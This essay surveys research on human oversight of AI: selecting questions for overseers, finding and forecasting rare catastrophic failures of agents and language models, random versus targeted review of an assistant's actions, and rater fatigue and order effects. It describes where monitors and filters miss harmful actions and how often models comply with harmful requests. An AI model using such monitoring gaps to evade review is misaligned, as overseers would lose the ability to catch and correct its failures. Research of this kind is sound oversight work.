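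Even work on dangerous situations uses the same kinds of rule. *General Hazard Detection* (2026) describes a system that asks people about cases where a model's judgments are inconsistent or unconfident, and trains on the model's own labels for the rest. If the model confidently labels a serious hazard as safe, that label goes into the training data unchecked. Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2025), in *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained small agents on games and on controlling blood glucose in simulated patients with diabetes. Asking simulated trainers about the actions whose merit was most uncertain sped up learning in most tasks. The rule gave no extra weight to actions that could seriously injure a patient.

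Most of these evaluations could not have detected a change in rare failures. Lin and colleagues scored responses to 100 prompts and Asghari and colleagues to 1,000, too few to reliably catch a catastrophic failure that happens on 1 prompt in 1,000. If better questions cut that failure rate in half, a developer would need about 47,000 randomly chosen test prompts for each selection rule to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level.

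## How rare failures are found so that people can judge them

A rule for choosing queries can only select from the cases available. The experiments with language models drew their cases from ordinary prompts and responses, which almost never include a catastrophe. Before asking overseers about a wiped shared drive, for example, a developer has to produce a case in which that happens. Researchers have produced such cases by using a learned predictor to search for likely failures, by generating hypothetical behavior, and by paying people to look for mistakes.

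### Searching with a predictor trained on weaker agents

In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), Uesato, Kumar and colleagues looked for failures of trained agents in two simulators. In one, the agent drove a car and failed if it hit a wall. In the other, it controlled a humanoid and failed if it fell. Each run began with randomly drawn conditions, such as the shape of the track or the humanoid's starting posture.

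After about 300,000 training runs, a typical humanoid agent fell only once in 110,000 runs, so collecting enough falls from the trained agent to train a failure predictor would have taken longer than training the agent. Uesato and colleagues instead trained the predictor on records from earlier in training, when the agent fell often. The predictor takes a starting condition and a stage of training and estimates the probability of failure. The search draws a batch of starting conditions, runs the agent on the one with the highest predicted probability, and repeats with a new batch until the agent fails.

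| | Random runs | Runs chosen with the predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Driving: runs to find a failure | 1,000 | 5 |
| Humanoid: runs to find a failure | 110,000 | 33 |
| Driving: time | 2.7 hours | 6 minutes |
| Humanoid: time | 77 hours | 76 minutes |

These are medians over five agents in each simulator, and the times in the last column include training the predictor. The simulator detected each crash or fall, so no person had to judge the runs. Needing fewer runs would matter even more with human judges. At one minute per run, judging 33 runs would take about half an hour, while judging 110,000 would take more than 1,800 hours, close to a working year.

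The predicted probabilities don't have to be accurate, because a predictor that overestimates every probability a hundredfold still ranks the starting conditions in the same order. But the method works only if the finished agent fails in ways that resemble its earlier failures. Uesato and colleagues also tried rerunning the conditions that had caused failures in training, but one humanoid agent had learned to handle all of them and still fell in others. A predictor can generalize beyond the old cases, but it has no relevant failures to learn from if an assistant becomes dangerous only once it can use a tool that earlier versions couldn't.

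A search that finds questions for human overseers also needs variety. With a perfect failure predictor, the fastest way to find one failure is to keep testing the most dangerous starting condition, but an overseer would then see the same failure repeatedly.

### Asking about behavior that has not happened

A developer can't let an agent loose on a real database until it fails. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, proposed asking about imagined behavior instead. Their method, ReQueST, first learns a model of how the world responds to actions. It uses that model to compose short sequences of behavior, and a user labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe. Several reward models learn from the labels. ReQueST composes four kinds of sequence:

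- Behavior on which the reward models disagree most.
- Behavior with the highest predicted reward, to catch bad behavior that the reward models mistake for good.
- Behavior with the lowest predicted reward, to collect examples of danger.
- Behavior unlike anything the user has labeled.

Asking about the cases with the highest predicted reward can expose a confident error that all the reward models share, which choosing queries by disagreement between the models would miss. In one test, an agent had to cross a map to reach a goal without entering a trap. In training it started in the lower left corner, and its first examples led up and to the right, into the goal. The reward models wrongly predicted even higher reward farther in that direction, so the first queries chosen for high reward were in the far corner, beyond the goal. The user labeled them neutral, which corrected the mistake. Later,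 the queries chosen for low reward clustered inside the trap.

Reddy and colleagues then started the agent in the upper right corner, close to the trap. With ReQueST, the reward model recognized every unsafe position in the test data, and the agent never entered the trap. Two other methods gathered answers only about places the agent had visited in training. They learned about none of the unsafe positions, and their agents failed 75% of the time.

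This test favored imagined behavior because the researchers had put the trap where the agent rarely went in training. When they tested the agent from its usual starting point, ReQueST did no better than the other methods, and sometimes worse. Its advantage seems to be that it prepares the agent for situations that ordinary use hasn't yet produced.

Imagined cases can also become too strange to judge. ReQueST therefore chooses the sequence with the highest value of

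usefulness of the query + λ × log(probability of the sequence under the world model)

A larger λ gives more realistic sequences. In the map test, the agent could learn the task only with λ at zero, because a realistic sequence would never have reached the trap. In a car-racing game, the best setting allowed only sequences that were possible under the world model, and looser settings produced videos that made no sense. Asking about danger on purpose also helped in this game. Of the four kinds of query, removing the lowest-reward ones hurt performance most, because they supplied most of the examples of a car leaving the road.

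All of these users were simulated. Rahtz, Varma and colleagues repeated the approach with real people and a three-dimensional arena in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (2022). An agent collected apples in the arena and could fall off the edge. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring the arena, with instructions not to fall, and the recordings trained the world model. One contractor then spent 10 hours watching imagined clips and drawing a curve to show how good each moment was. The first 500 clips came from random actions, and the other 200 were ones the reward model rated especially high or low.

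The whole process involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls than standard reinforcement learning, and nearly all of those were the contractors' own slips while exploring. The agent ate two of the three apples on average. When Rahtz and colleagues removed every recording that contained a fall and retrained everything, the agent was about as safe as before. People could apparently teach the agent to avoid the edge from clips of it getting close.

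Only 10 of the 170 hours went on answering queries, and most of the time went on learning how the world works. A developer with a good simulator could skip most of that learning. The experiment is weaker evidence about unfamiliar dangers, because the contractor had instructions to give low scores near the edge. It tested whether a person can apply a known rule to imagined clips, and an overseer looking at an assistant's imagined plan may have no such rule.

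### Paying people to find confident errors

People can also look for failures in places where no model would search. *Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011) studied classifiers that kept advertisements off web pages containing hate speech or adult material. Hate speech appears on fewer than 1 page in 1,000. If a classifier correctly labels 95% of hate speech pages and 95% of harmless pages, someone checking random pages has to read about 20,000 to find one page of hate speech that it missed, and will also find about 1,000 harmless pages that it wrongly flagged. Checking the pages on which the classifier is least certain finds errors faster, but its developers could already suspect those errors.

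Attenberg and colleagues wanted the errors that the classifier made with confidence, so they recruited people through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and paid them to submit pages that would fool it. The payment rule took several attempts:

1. Workers earned one cent for every five pages and up to 50 cents for each page that fooled the classifier. They then waited minutes or hours for a trusted judge to confirm the result and couldn't tell whether they were doing well.
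2. The classifier's verdict appeared at once. Workers discovered that harmless pages wrongly flagged as hate speech were much easier to find than the reverse, and sent those. Some submitted random pages and insisted that the classifier was wrong.
3. Separate tasks asked for each type of error, which let the researchers quickly reject pages of the wrong type.
4. The bonus rose with the classifier's confidence in its wrong answer, so a page it had called harmless with full confidence earned the most.

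The comparison sample had equal numbers of pages from each level of the classifier's confidence, a design that finds more errors than purely random sampling.

| Share of checked pages that were errors | Sample across confidence levels | Submitted by paid workers |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 9% | 27% |
| Adult material | 16% | 25% |

These percentages don't reflect all of the workers' effort, because workers could see the classification before submitting a page and discard any number of failed attempts. The kind of error is more informative than the percentage. In a quarter of the errors that workers found, the classifier had labeled an objectionable page harmless with complete confidence, whereas most errors in the comparison sample were near misses.

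A new model could also learn to sort the workers' finds accurately, which suggests that the classifier had overlooked whole areas rather than scattered odd pages. That model did poorly on the errors from the comparison sample, and a model trained on those errors did poorly on the workers' finds, so each method was finding mistakes that the other missed.

The bonus depended on the classifier's confidence and ignored how much harm an error would do, which is a gap for an overseer concerned with catastrophe. The second attempt shows that people readily submit whatever is easiest to find, so a developer who wants them to find dangerous failures would have to pay more for those.

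### Forecasting failures from a small test

Finding a failure doesn't reveal how often it would happen in use. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a search can turn up cases too rare to matter and can miss real ones by looking at the wrong kind of input. They try to predict what a language model will do over many thousands of prompts by testing it on far fewer.

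A test normally records whether each prompt produced a harmful response. Jones and colleagues estimate the probability p that it would, which carries information even when every response in the test was harmless. They convert p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises. For the most dangerous prompts, they assume a straight line:

ln(share of prompts scoring above ψ) = aψ + b

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. The score to expect from the worst of n prompts is the one that a share 1/n exceeds, which gives

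ψ(n) = −(ln n + b) / a

Suppose the worst 1% of prompts each have at least a 1-in-10,000 chance of producing a harmful response, and the worst 0.1% at least a 1-in-1,000 chance. Between these two thresholds, −ln p falls by a quarter, and the straight line implies that it falls by the same proportion with every further tenfold increase in prompts. The worst of 10,000 prompts should then have about a 0.6% chance of producing a harmful response, and the worst of 100,000 about a 2% chance.

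Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using four of Anthropic's models from 2024. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast how dangerous the worst of up to 90,000 prompts would be. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% when they used 900 prompts to forecast for 90,000. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. The method underestimated the danger in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

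Most of these tests used the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which a computer can calculate without generating any responses. A smaller test generated responses and searched them for a keyword, and its forecasts were still accurate. The method also did well at predicting how often a model would choose power-seeking answers to multiple-choice questions, though such answers may be weak evidence of what an agent does with real tools.

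Forecasts can guide the search for failures too. Jones and colleagues used forecasts from small trials to choose between a cheap model and an expensive one for writing test prompts. They picked the more productive model 63% of the time, and 79% of the time when one model's worst prompt was more than a hundred times as dangerous as the other's.

The straight-line forecast can't account for a kind of failure that the test didn't cover. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows that the forecast usually errs on the high side, which is safer, but can come out too low when the test misses a rare group of prompts with a high failure rate. Suppose 1 prompt in 5,000 mentions a legal hold and the model mishandles half of those. A test of 1,000 prompts has an 82% chance of containing none. In 100,000 prompts, about 20 will mention a legal hold, and the model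 will fail on about 10 of them. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when people start using a model differently, and new uses would make such gaps more likely.

### Correcting for a deliberate search

Importance weighting turns the results of a deliberate search into an estimate of the ordinary failure rate. Let p(x) be the probability that case x comes up in ordinary use, and let h(x) be 1 if the case is harmful and 0 if not. The failure rate is the total probability of the harmful cases:

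P = Σ p(x) h(x)

Now suppose that a reviewer picks cases with different probabilities, q(x), which favor the suspicious ones. Multiplying and dividing by q(x) changes nothing:

P = Σ q(x) × [p(x) / q(x)] × h(x)

The right-hand side is the average of [p(x) / q(x)] × h(x) over cases picked with probabilities q. The reviewer can therefore check n such cases and calculate

estimated P = (1/n) × Σ [p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)] × h(xᵢ)

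If the reviewer was ten times as likely to pick a case as ordinary use is to produce it, that case counts one-tenth as much. The estimate is right on average for any q, as long as q(x) is above zero for every harmful case that could occur, but the choice of q determines how much the estimate varies. Ideally, the reviewer would pick only harmful cases, in proportion to how often each one occurs. Every weight would then equal P, so a single review would give the exact answer, but picking this way requires knowing in advance which cases are harmful.

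Uesato and colleagues used their failure predictor in place of that knowledge. Because the same starting condition can end in success or failure, the best rule in their setting is to sample each condition in proportion to its ordinary probability times the square root of its chance of failure. If two conditions are equally common and one is 100 times as likely to cause a fall, it is sampled 10 times as often. To get within a factor of three of the true failure rate with 95% confidence, they needed 15,000 humanoid runs instead of 510,000, and 750 driving runs instead of 11,000. The 34-fold saving on the humanoid is far below the roughly 3,000-fold saving in finding one fall, because an estimate has to account for every kind of failure, while a search can stop at the first one it finds.

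Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, applied importance weighting to language models' responses. They gave five models 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B complied harmfully with 1.6% of them when it gave only its single most likely response, but it gave at least one harmful response to 74% when it answered each request 10,000 times. To measure such small probabilities with fewer samples, Angell and colleagues sampled from an altered version of the model that misbehaves more often, then weighted each response by its probability in the original model divided by its probability in the altered one. If a harmful response has a probability of 10% in the altered model and 0.01% in the original, its weight is 0.001. It will appear in about 50 of 500 samples from the altered model, so the estimate is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or 1 in 10,000.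 If all 500 samples came from the original model, the response would not appear 95% of the time.

Their estimates matched those from direct sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They also found that innocently rewording a request could change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude, so an accurate estimate for one wording doesn't reliably predict the probability for another.

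Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, measure failures that safety training has made rare. They compare the model before and after that training, then reverse the change and keep going past the original model until the failure is common. In one example, a model writes code to compare two secret tokens and fails if the code's running time could leak information about them. Two thousand samples usually contain no failure, even from the model without safety training, but 1,024 samples from the altered model contained 124 failures.

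ALE then works back to the real model. Let α measure how far the exaggeration goes, with 4.5 for that batch, 0 for the model before safety training and −1 for the model after it. ALE takes the failure rate at 4.5 and the slope s of its logarithm there, and extends a straight line:

ln P(−1) = ln P(4.5) − 5.5 × s

One batch is enough to estimate both quantities, because s equals how fast a failure's log-probability changes with α, averaged over the failures. For example, a slope of 1.7 would give a rate of about 1 in 95,000, and a slope only 10% steeper would make the estimate 2.5 times smaller. ALE combines this line with importance weighting, and 37 of its 41 estimates came within a factor of three of the rate from direct sampling. It estimated rates of about 1 in 100,000 with at most about 1,000 labeled responses. A program labeled the responses, but people could realistically judge that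 many, though not the hundreds of thousands that direct sampling may need.

Any altered model may fail in different ways from the real one. A comment on *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, a post about a related method, gives the hypothetical example of a model that can insult its user with either of two words. The alteration makes only one word more common, so the forecast leaves out insults that use the other. Reichherzer and colleagues ran into this problem. Importance weighting was the more accurate method for short pieces of code that could fail in only one way, but it sometimes made large errors on longer pieces with several kinds of failure. Extending the line avoided the largest of those errors.

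In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample from the unaltered model and repeatedly shift effort toward unfinished responses that look likely to end in failure. This still depends on recognizing early signs of failure, so responses that show none will get little effort.

### Why some reviews should stay random

Suppose an assistant has proposed 100,000 actions, and an automatic filter marks 500 of them as suspicious. The overseers can review 1,000 actions. They review 100 of the suspicious ones, chosen at random, and find 10 harmful ones. They also review 900 of the other 99,500, again chosen at random, and find none.

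Each suspicious action they reviewed stands for 500/100 = 5, and each of the others stands for 99,500/900, or about 111. The importance-weighted estimate is therefore

10 × 5 + 0 × 111 = 50 harmful actions

The estimate of 50 is uncertain, because finding 10 in a sample of 100 is consistent with about 25 to 90 harmful actions among the 500. The estimate of zero is far more uncertain, because by the 3/n bound, 900 clean reviews still allow a failure rate of about 0.33%, or about 330 harmful actions among the 99,500. If 50 were hidden there, the overseers would have had a 64% chance of missing them all, and would then have estimated half the true total. If they had found one, the estimate would have risen from 50 to 161. The method is right on average, but with failures this rare its estimates are usually too low and occasionally much too high.

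The table compares three ways to divide the 1,000 reviews if 50 of the suspicious actions are harmful. The last column assumes that reviewers find no harmful actions among the unmarked ones.

| Reviews | Harmful actions found, on average | Harmful actions that could remain among the unmarked |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 at random from all actions | 0.5 | 300 |
| 100 suspicious, 900 others | 10 | 330 |
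| All 500 suspicious, 500 others | 50 | 600 |

Targeted reviews find harm because one in ten suspicious actions is harmful, but they provide no information about the unmarked actions. Random reviews of the unmarked actions will probably find no harm, but they help estimate an upper limit on how many harmful actions the filter could have missed. If the overseers can still stop the actions, they should review the 400 remaining suspicious ones first, which would prevent about 40 harmful actions. Another 400 random reviews would only lower the upper limit from 330 missed harmful actions to about 230.

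Companies already combine the two kinds of review. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a daily estimate of how much of the content users see on a platform breaks its rules. A model's risk score makes some items more likely to be reviewed, but it doesn't decide whether they break the rules, and the estimate divides by each item's chance of selection. Relying too heavily on the score makes the estimate less stable because a few items get very large weights. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) protects against unreliable scores by first dividing the cases into groups, then favoring the suspicious ones within each group.

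The limit of 330 is on the number of actions, regardless of how bad they are. If only deletions can do serious damage, the overseers can get a much tighter limit on catastrophes by using their random reviews on the unmarked deletions.

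## How fatigue and question order change answers

Overseers who review 1,000 actions may judge the last one less carefully than the first, or judge it differently because of what they saw just before. Transport economists and market researchers have studied both problems for decades because they also ask each person a long series of similar questions. Their surveys measure how consistently people answer and which features sway them, but not how often a tired person approves something disastrous, so the results apply more directly to training a reward model than to approving actions.

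### Estimating a scale for each position

If people get tired or bored, their answers become noisier and the scale falls. If they get better at the task, it rises. Researchers look for these changes by fitting one set of partworths to all the answers, with a separate multiplier α for each position t in the questionnaire:

value of an option at position t = αₜ × (sum of its partworths) + random error

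They set α to 1 at one position, usually the first, and estimate the others relative to it. Suppose an overseer values one assistant 2 units more than another. When α is 1, the overseer picks the better assistant 88% of the time. If the overseer picks it only 80% of the time when the same comparison comes tenth, α₁₀ is 0.7.

The order of the questions has to vary from person to person. If everyone gets the hardest question tenth, its difficulty looks like fatigue.

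A change of scale also has to multiply all the partworths by the same number. If the partworths for undoing and speed fall from 2 and 1 to 1.4 and 0.7, people have become noisier, but if they change to 1.4 and 1.3, no single multiplier fits and people are making a different trade-off. Researchers check for this by fitting separate partworths at each position and testing whether they explain the answers much better than one rescaled set. Even when a single multiplier fits, α shows only the net effect of learning and fatigue, so someone who learns and tires at the same rate appears not to change.

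### Surveys with and without a decline

The best-known evidence of fatigue comes from Bradley and Daly's *Use of the logit scaling approach to test for rank-order and fatigue* (1994). In a survey for Dutch Railways, 243 people chose between train services that differed in fare, travel time, number of transfers and comfort. The first pair was a practice question in which one service was clearly better. A computer then presented pairs from a set of nine services, in random order, until it could infer the person's full ranking, which took 10 to 16 choices. The table gives the scale relative to the second choice. The last row gives the square of this scale, which is the relative information from a balanced comparison.

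| Position of the choice | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 | 15 or later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | 1.00 | 1.22 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.59 | 0.24 |
| Relative information | 1.00 | 1.49 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.35 | 0.06 |

By these estimates, five balanced comparisons in positions 11 to 15 provide about as much information together as one in position 2. Bradley and Daly advised asking no more than about ten comparisons. The noise hardly affected the estimated trade-offs. They estimated that an hour of travel time was worth 11.60 guilders when they ignored the change in noise and 11.24 when they allowed for it.

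Savage and Waldman (2008), in *Learning and fatigue during choice experiments*, asked people about high-speed internet service, some by mail and others online. The mail answers stayed consistent throughout the series of questions, while the quality of the online answers declined. Most overseers work on a screen, so the online result is more worrying for AI developers.

In *Not bored yet*, Hess, Hensher and Daly (2012) tested whether Daly's earlier finding was typical. They analyzed five travel surveys from four countries, each with 8 to 16 choices in random order. The table shows most of their samples, with the scale of the first choice set to 1.

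| Sample | Choices per person | Scale at second choice | Scale at last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta toll roads, sample 1 | 8 | 1.04 | 1.00 |
| Atlanta toll roads, sample 2 | 8 | 1.11 | 1.17 |
| Atlanta toll roads, sample 3 | 8 | 1.00 | 1.23 |
| Rail time, cost and safety | 15 | 1.19 | 1.61 |
| Danish commuters | 8 | 0.94 | 1.21 |
| Danish non-commuters | 8 | 0.35 | 0.61 |
| Sydney commuters | 16 | 1.00 | 1.34 |
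| Sydney non-commuters | 16 | 1.27 | 1.09 |

Many of these differences are within the margin of error, and there is no general decline. The clear increases in the second and third Atlanta samples suggest learning. The one large fall, among Danish non-commuters, happened between the first and second choices, which is too early for fatigue. Hess and colleagues found that these people strongly tended to pick the left-hand option in the first question. This made their first answers easy to predict, which produced a high scale in the model. A high scale can therefore reflect a thoughtless habit instead of careful judgment.

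Hess and colleagues suggest that the Dutch survey differed because people got bored of seeing the same nine services. The software may also have produced part of the decline. Nine services make 36 pairs, so to rank them in about 13 choices it presumably skipped pairs whose outcome followed from earlier answers. Suppose half of the respondents prefer train A to train B by 4 units and the other half are indifferent. Earlier answers settle this pair more often for the first group, so the people who see it late are mainly the indifferent ones, who pick A half the time. An analyst who assumes that everyone prefers A by the average of 2 units expects 88% of choices to be A, and concludes that people have stopped paying attention. Bradley and Daly found no decline when they replaced the real answers with simulated ones, but they gave every simulated respondent the same partworths, so their test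 could not have revealed this problem.

Averages can also obscure changes in some people's answers. Campbell, Boeri and colleagues (2015), in *Learning, fatigue and preference formation in discrete choice experiments*, analyzed 16 choices about paying to save rare fish from each of 624 people in Ireland. For the whole sample, the scale was about 12% lower in the last four choices than in the previous four. A more detailed model put about two-thirds of people in a group whose preferences and consistency never changed. Most of the rest changed both early and late in the questionnaire, which Campbell and colleagues interpret as learning followed by fatigue. They divided the questionnaire at the points that best fit the data, so these patterns may be less clear in new data.

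### Thirty choices in a row

In 2015, political scientists tested a much longer questionnaire, in which 4,921 workers on Mechanical Turk and 1,613 members of a commercial survey panel each made 30 choices between hypothetical presidential candidates. Each person saw between 4 and 20 features of the candidates, always including education and party. The table shows how much each of these two features changed the probability that the Mechanical Turk workers chose a candidate.

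| Feature | First choice | Second choice | Thirtieth choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 0.186 | 0.152 | 0.140 |
| Party | 0.263 | 0.238 | 0.233 |

Most of the decline came between the first choice and the second. Over the next 28 choices, the effect of education fell by 8% and the effect of party by 2%, both within the margin of error. The commercial panel gave similar results.

These were experienced survey takers answering questions about a familiar subject, and the researchers warn that fatigue may set in sooner with complex policies. Respondents can also choose a candidate by party alone, so a stable party effect is weak evidence that they were paying attention. The effects of other features, such as age and military service, were also stable, which is better evidence. Reading an agent's plan for a database takes more effort than comparing two candidates, and someone who labels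 data all day makes many more than 30 choices.

Answers are noisy even when fatigue plays no part. Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, repeated eight published studies with 9,472 respondents. People who saw the same pair of options twice, moments apart, made the same choice only about 75% of the time. If each answer has the same independent chance τ of being wrong, the two answers agree with probability

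(1 − τ)² + τ² = 0.75, which gives τ ≈ 0.15

About 15% of answers would then fail to reflect the person's own preference. If the scale fell to 0.7 of its starting value, that error rate would rise to about 23%, so eliminating fatigue would still leave most of the errors.

### Anchoring, learning and strategic answers

Earlier questions can change an answer even when the overseer isn't tired. In *Choice set awareness and ordering effects in discrete choice experiments*, Bateman, Carson and colleagues (2008) asked people to make repeated choices about drinking water quality. Some knew about the whole series in advance, while others discovered the questions one at a time. The researchers also systematically varied the order. Both the advance notice and the order affected the answers.

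The later journal version, *Ordering effects and choice set awareness in repeat-response stated preference studies* (Day, Bateman and colleagues, 2012), separates the effect of a question's position from the effect of what earlier questions offered. Day and colleagues found robust order effects, which changed but did not disappear when people saw all the choices in advance. In *Ordering anomalies in choice experiments*, Day and Pinto Prades (2010) also found that answers depend on the particular sequence of questions, not just on position. The effects involved both the price and the good on offer, and they compounded over a series of choices.

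At least three processes could produce such effects, and each calls for a different response from a developer.

| Process | Example with the office assistant | Typical sign |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | After a request to delete 5,000 files, deleting 50 seems minor | The answer depends on how extreme the earlier options were |
| Learning the task | The owner works out what "archive" means after a few questions | Answers become more consistent whatever the earlier options were |
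| Strategic answering | The owner refuses a plan because an earlier one saved as much time with less risk | The owner refuses mainly when they have already seen better terms |

People may also discover what they want as they answer, which changes their partworths as well as their consistency. In that case, later answers are better evidence of their true preferences than early ones.

Scheufele and Bennett (2010), in *Ordering effects and strategic response in discrete choice experiments*, tested whether Sydney residents answered strategically. Each person made four choices between paying to preserve a natural area on the coast and paying nothing. The researchers noted whether each price was the lowest or highest the person had seen so far. Someone trying to pay as little as possible would always refuse a price above an earlier one for similar protection. People did not follow that rule strictly,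 but earlier prices still seemed to affect their choices, possibly more so as they answered more questions. The evidence on motives is mixed, since Scheufele and Bennett note that Day and Pinto Prades found little support for a strategic explanation.

An overseer who approves an agent's actions has more reason than most survey respondents to answer strategically, because a refused agent often comes back with another plan. "No" may mean "find a safer way" rather than "never do this". A developer who treats every refusal as a prohibition in training would then teach the agent that some acceptable actions are forbidden. Giving overseers a separate answer for each meaning would remove much of the ambiguity.

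### Order effects among people who label data

People who label data for AI systems show similar effects. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) describes an experiment in which people judged whether tweets contained hate speech and whether they contained offensive language. They labeled 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when that question came first, and 39.3% when it came second. Classifiers trained on the two sets of labels would learn different standards. In *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn found in three datasets that people's labels depended on the item they had just seen. Sometimes the next label moved toward the previous one, and sometimes it moved away. One annotator in *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) noticed the second effect, a tendency to give texts lower subjectivity scores after several highly subjective ones in a row.

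In *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation* (2022), 240 workers rated five items one at a time, with two workers for each of the 120 possible orders. Average scores for good and bad items were closer together at the start than at the end, probably because people avoid extreme scores until they know the range. If severity ratings work the same way, an overseer who rates a wiped database first will score it as milder than one who rates it last. Being alert doesn't help, because an overseer has nothing to compare the first items with.

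Evidence of fatigue among labelers is harder to interpret. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) followed three annotators through successive batches of text. On average, they gave the same label 1.4 to 1.5 times in a row at first and 1.7 to 1.9 times in the late batches, where their agreement with each other also fell most steeply. This could be satisficing (giving an acceptable answer with little effort). But a change in the texts could also lengthen the runs. With three equally common labels in random order, the average run is 1.5. If one label becomes correct for 60% of texts and the other two for 20% each, the average rises to 1.8 with no loss of attention.

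Random order and hidden repeats help to separate these explanations. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a stylistic habit in research papers, two annotators labeled sentences in random order, with 80 sentences appearing twice. One annotator gave the same label both times for 61 of these, and the other for 67. One annotator's rate of "annoying" labels for recent papers rose from 5.6% in the first batch to 10.0% in the second, which they labeled on a different day, but was flat within each batch. This looks more like a change of standard between days than a gradual decline in attention. Because the order was random, the change affected every group of sentences alike, so comparisons between groups remained fairly reliable.

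In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators from two datasets, and the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. The removed annotators may also have had different values, so careless answers may not explain the whole change. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating questions, varying their wording and randomizing their order to find out which answers reflect a stable view. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes an audit to check whether changes in raters' state during a session distort their labels in a consistent direction. Such a distortion would be worse than random noise because collecting more labels under the same conditions would not average it out.

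### Where to place the most consequential questions

The information in a balanced comparison is proportional to the square of the scale, so if the scale falls from 1 to 0.7, the comparison gives about half as much information (0.7² = 0.49). A developer would then need about two late comparisons to learn as much as from a single early one. But when the system will act on a single answer, the chance that the answer is wrong matters more than how much information it gives.

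Suppose the office assistant's owner will answer one question at a scale of 1 and another at 0.7, and the developer has to decide whether formatting or deletions gets the better position. With the same losses as before, a wrong answer costs 9,900 for formatting and an average of 24,900 for deletions (0.02 × 1,000,000 for forbidden deletions plus 0.98 × 5,000 for needless caution). The cost of the worse position is then

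average cost of a wrong answer × increase in the chance of a wrong answer

The gaps below measure how strongly the owner prefers the right answer.

| Question | Errors at scale 1 | Errors at scale 0.7 | Cost of the worse position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting, gap of 2 | 11.9% | 19.8% | 778 |
| Deletions, gap of 4 | 1.8% | 5.7% | 979 |
| Deletions, gap of 10 | 0.005% | 0.09% | 22 |
| Deletions, gap of 10, but the owner answers one late question in ten at random | 0.005% | 5.1% | 1,264 |

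With a gap of 4, deletions should get the better position, though the advantage over formatting is small. With a gap of 10, the logit model implies that even a tired owner will almost never answer wrong, so formatting should get the better position. The order reverses again in the last row, because someone who clicks without reading can miss an obvious danger as easily as a subtle one.

The best placement therefore depends on whether fatigue makes people weigh options less precisely or stop reading them. The multipliers in the travel surveys combine the two effects, and travel choices involve few obvious dangers. For questions about catastrophic actions, it seems wiser to assume that some late answers will be careless.

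That is a reason to place the most consequential questions early, but not first. Newcomers may still be learning the task, and the Danish non-commuters relied on a left-hand habit in their first answers. A practice question can help, but *Learning how to choose* warns that it may anchor later answers, so it should be about something unrelated. For severity ratings, the overseer should see examples from trivial to disastrous before rating anything.

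Questions about rules can also change answers to later questions about cases. *Distal order effects in stated preference surveys* found that the order of opinion questions early in a climate survey changed how much people were later willing to pay for climate policies. A developer who needs both kinds of answer could ask half of the overseers about rules first and the other half about cases first.

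Shorter sessions help only if people tire faster than they learn. By Bradley and Daly's estimates, two people who each answer seven balanced comparisons after the practice question provide about 48% more information than one person who answers 14. In the third Atlanta sample, where the scale kept rising, replacing one session of eight choices with two sessions of four would lose about 15% of the information. Developers should measure the trend for their own task before choosing a session length.

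Asking a second person may protect against catastrophe better than finding the ideal position for the question. With a gap of 4, one owner answering at a scale of 1 wrongly permits forbidden deletions 1.8% of the time. If two people answer independently at a scale of 0.7 and both must agree to allow deletions, the rate falls to 0.33%. The expected loss from forbidden deletions drops from 360 to 66, but the expected loss from needless refusals rises from 88 to 546. The total rises from 448 to 612, so a second person is worth asking only if avoiding the disaster matters more than the average loss.

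### Why part of an adaptive order should be random

Active selection makes fatigue hard to detect because it changes the questions as the session goes on. A program that uses utility balance asks an overseer to compare options that are closer and closer in value as it estimates the overseer's partworths more accurately. Late answers then look noisy even if the overseer is alert, as may have happened in the Dutch survey. If a program starts with the most dangerous actions and overseers approve more of the later ones, the later actions may be safer, the overseers may be tired, or the early dangers may have made everything afterward seem mild.

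The developer can separate these explanations by reserving some positions for questions the program does not choose. Suppose 200 overseers each answer 20 queries, and 4 of those, at random positions, are check questions drawn in random order from a fixed pool. That yields 800 check answers, about 400 from each half of the session. If the check questions have a gap of 2 and the scale falls from 1 to 0.7 between the halves, the share of answers matching the overseers' preferences falls from 88% to 80%. The difference is about three times its standard error, so the developer would probably notice it. The check questions use a fifth of the labeling budget, although their answers can also help train the reward model.

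Some check questions should involve obvious dangers, since answers to close comparisons reveal little about whether overseers have stopped reading. Asking a few questions both early and late in the session would show how often each overseer gives contradictory answers, but some may remember their first answer and repeat it.

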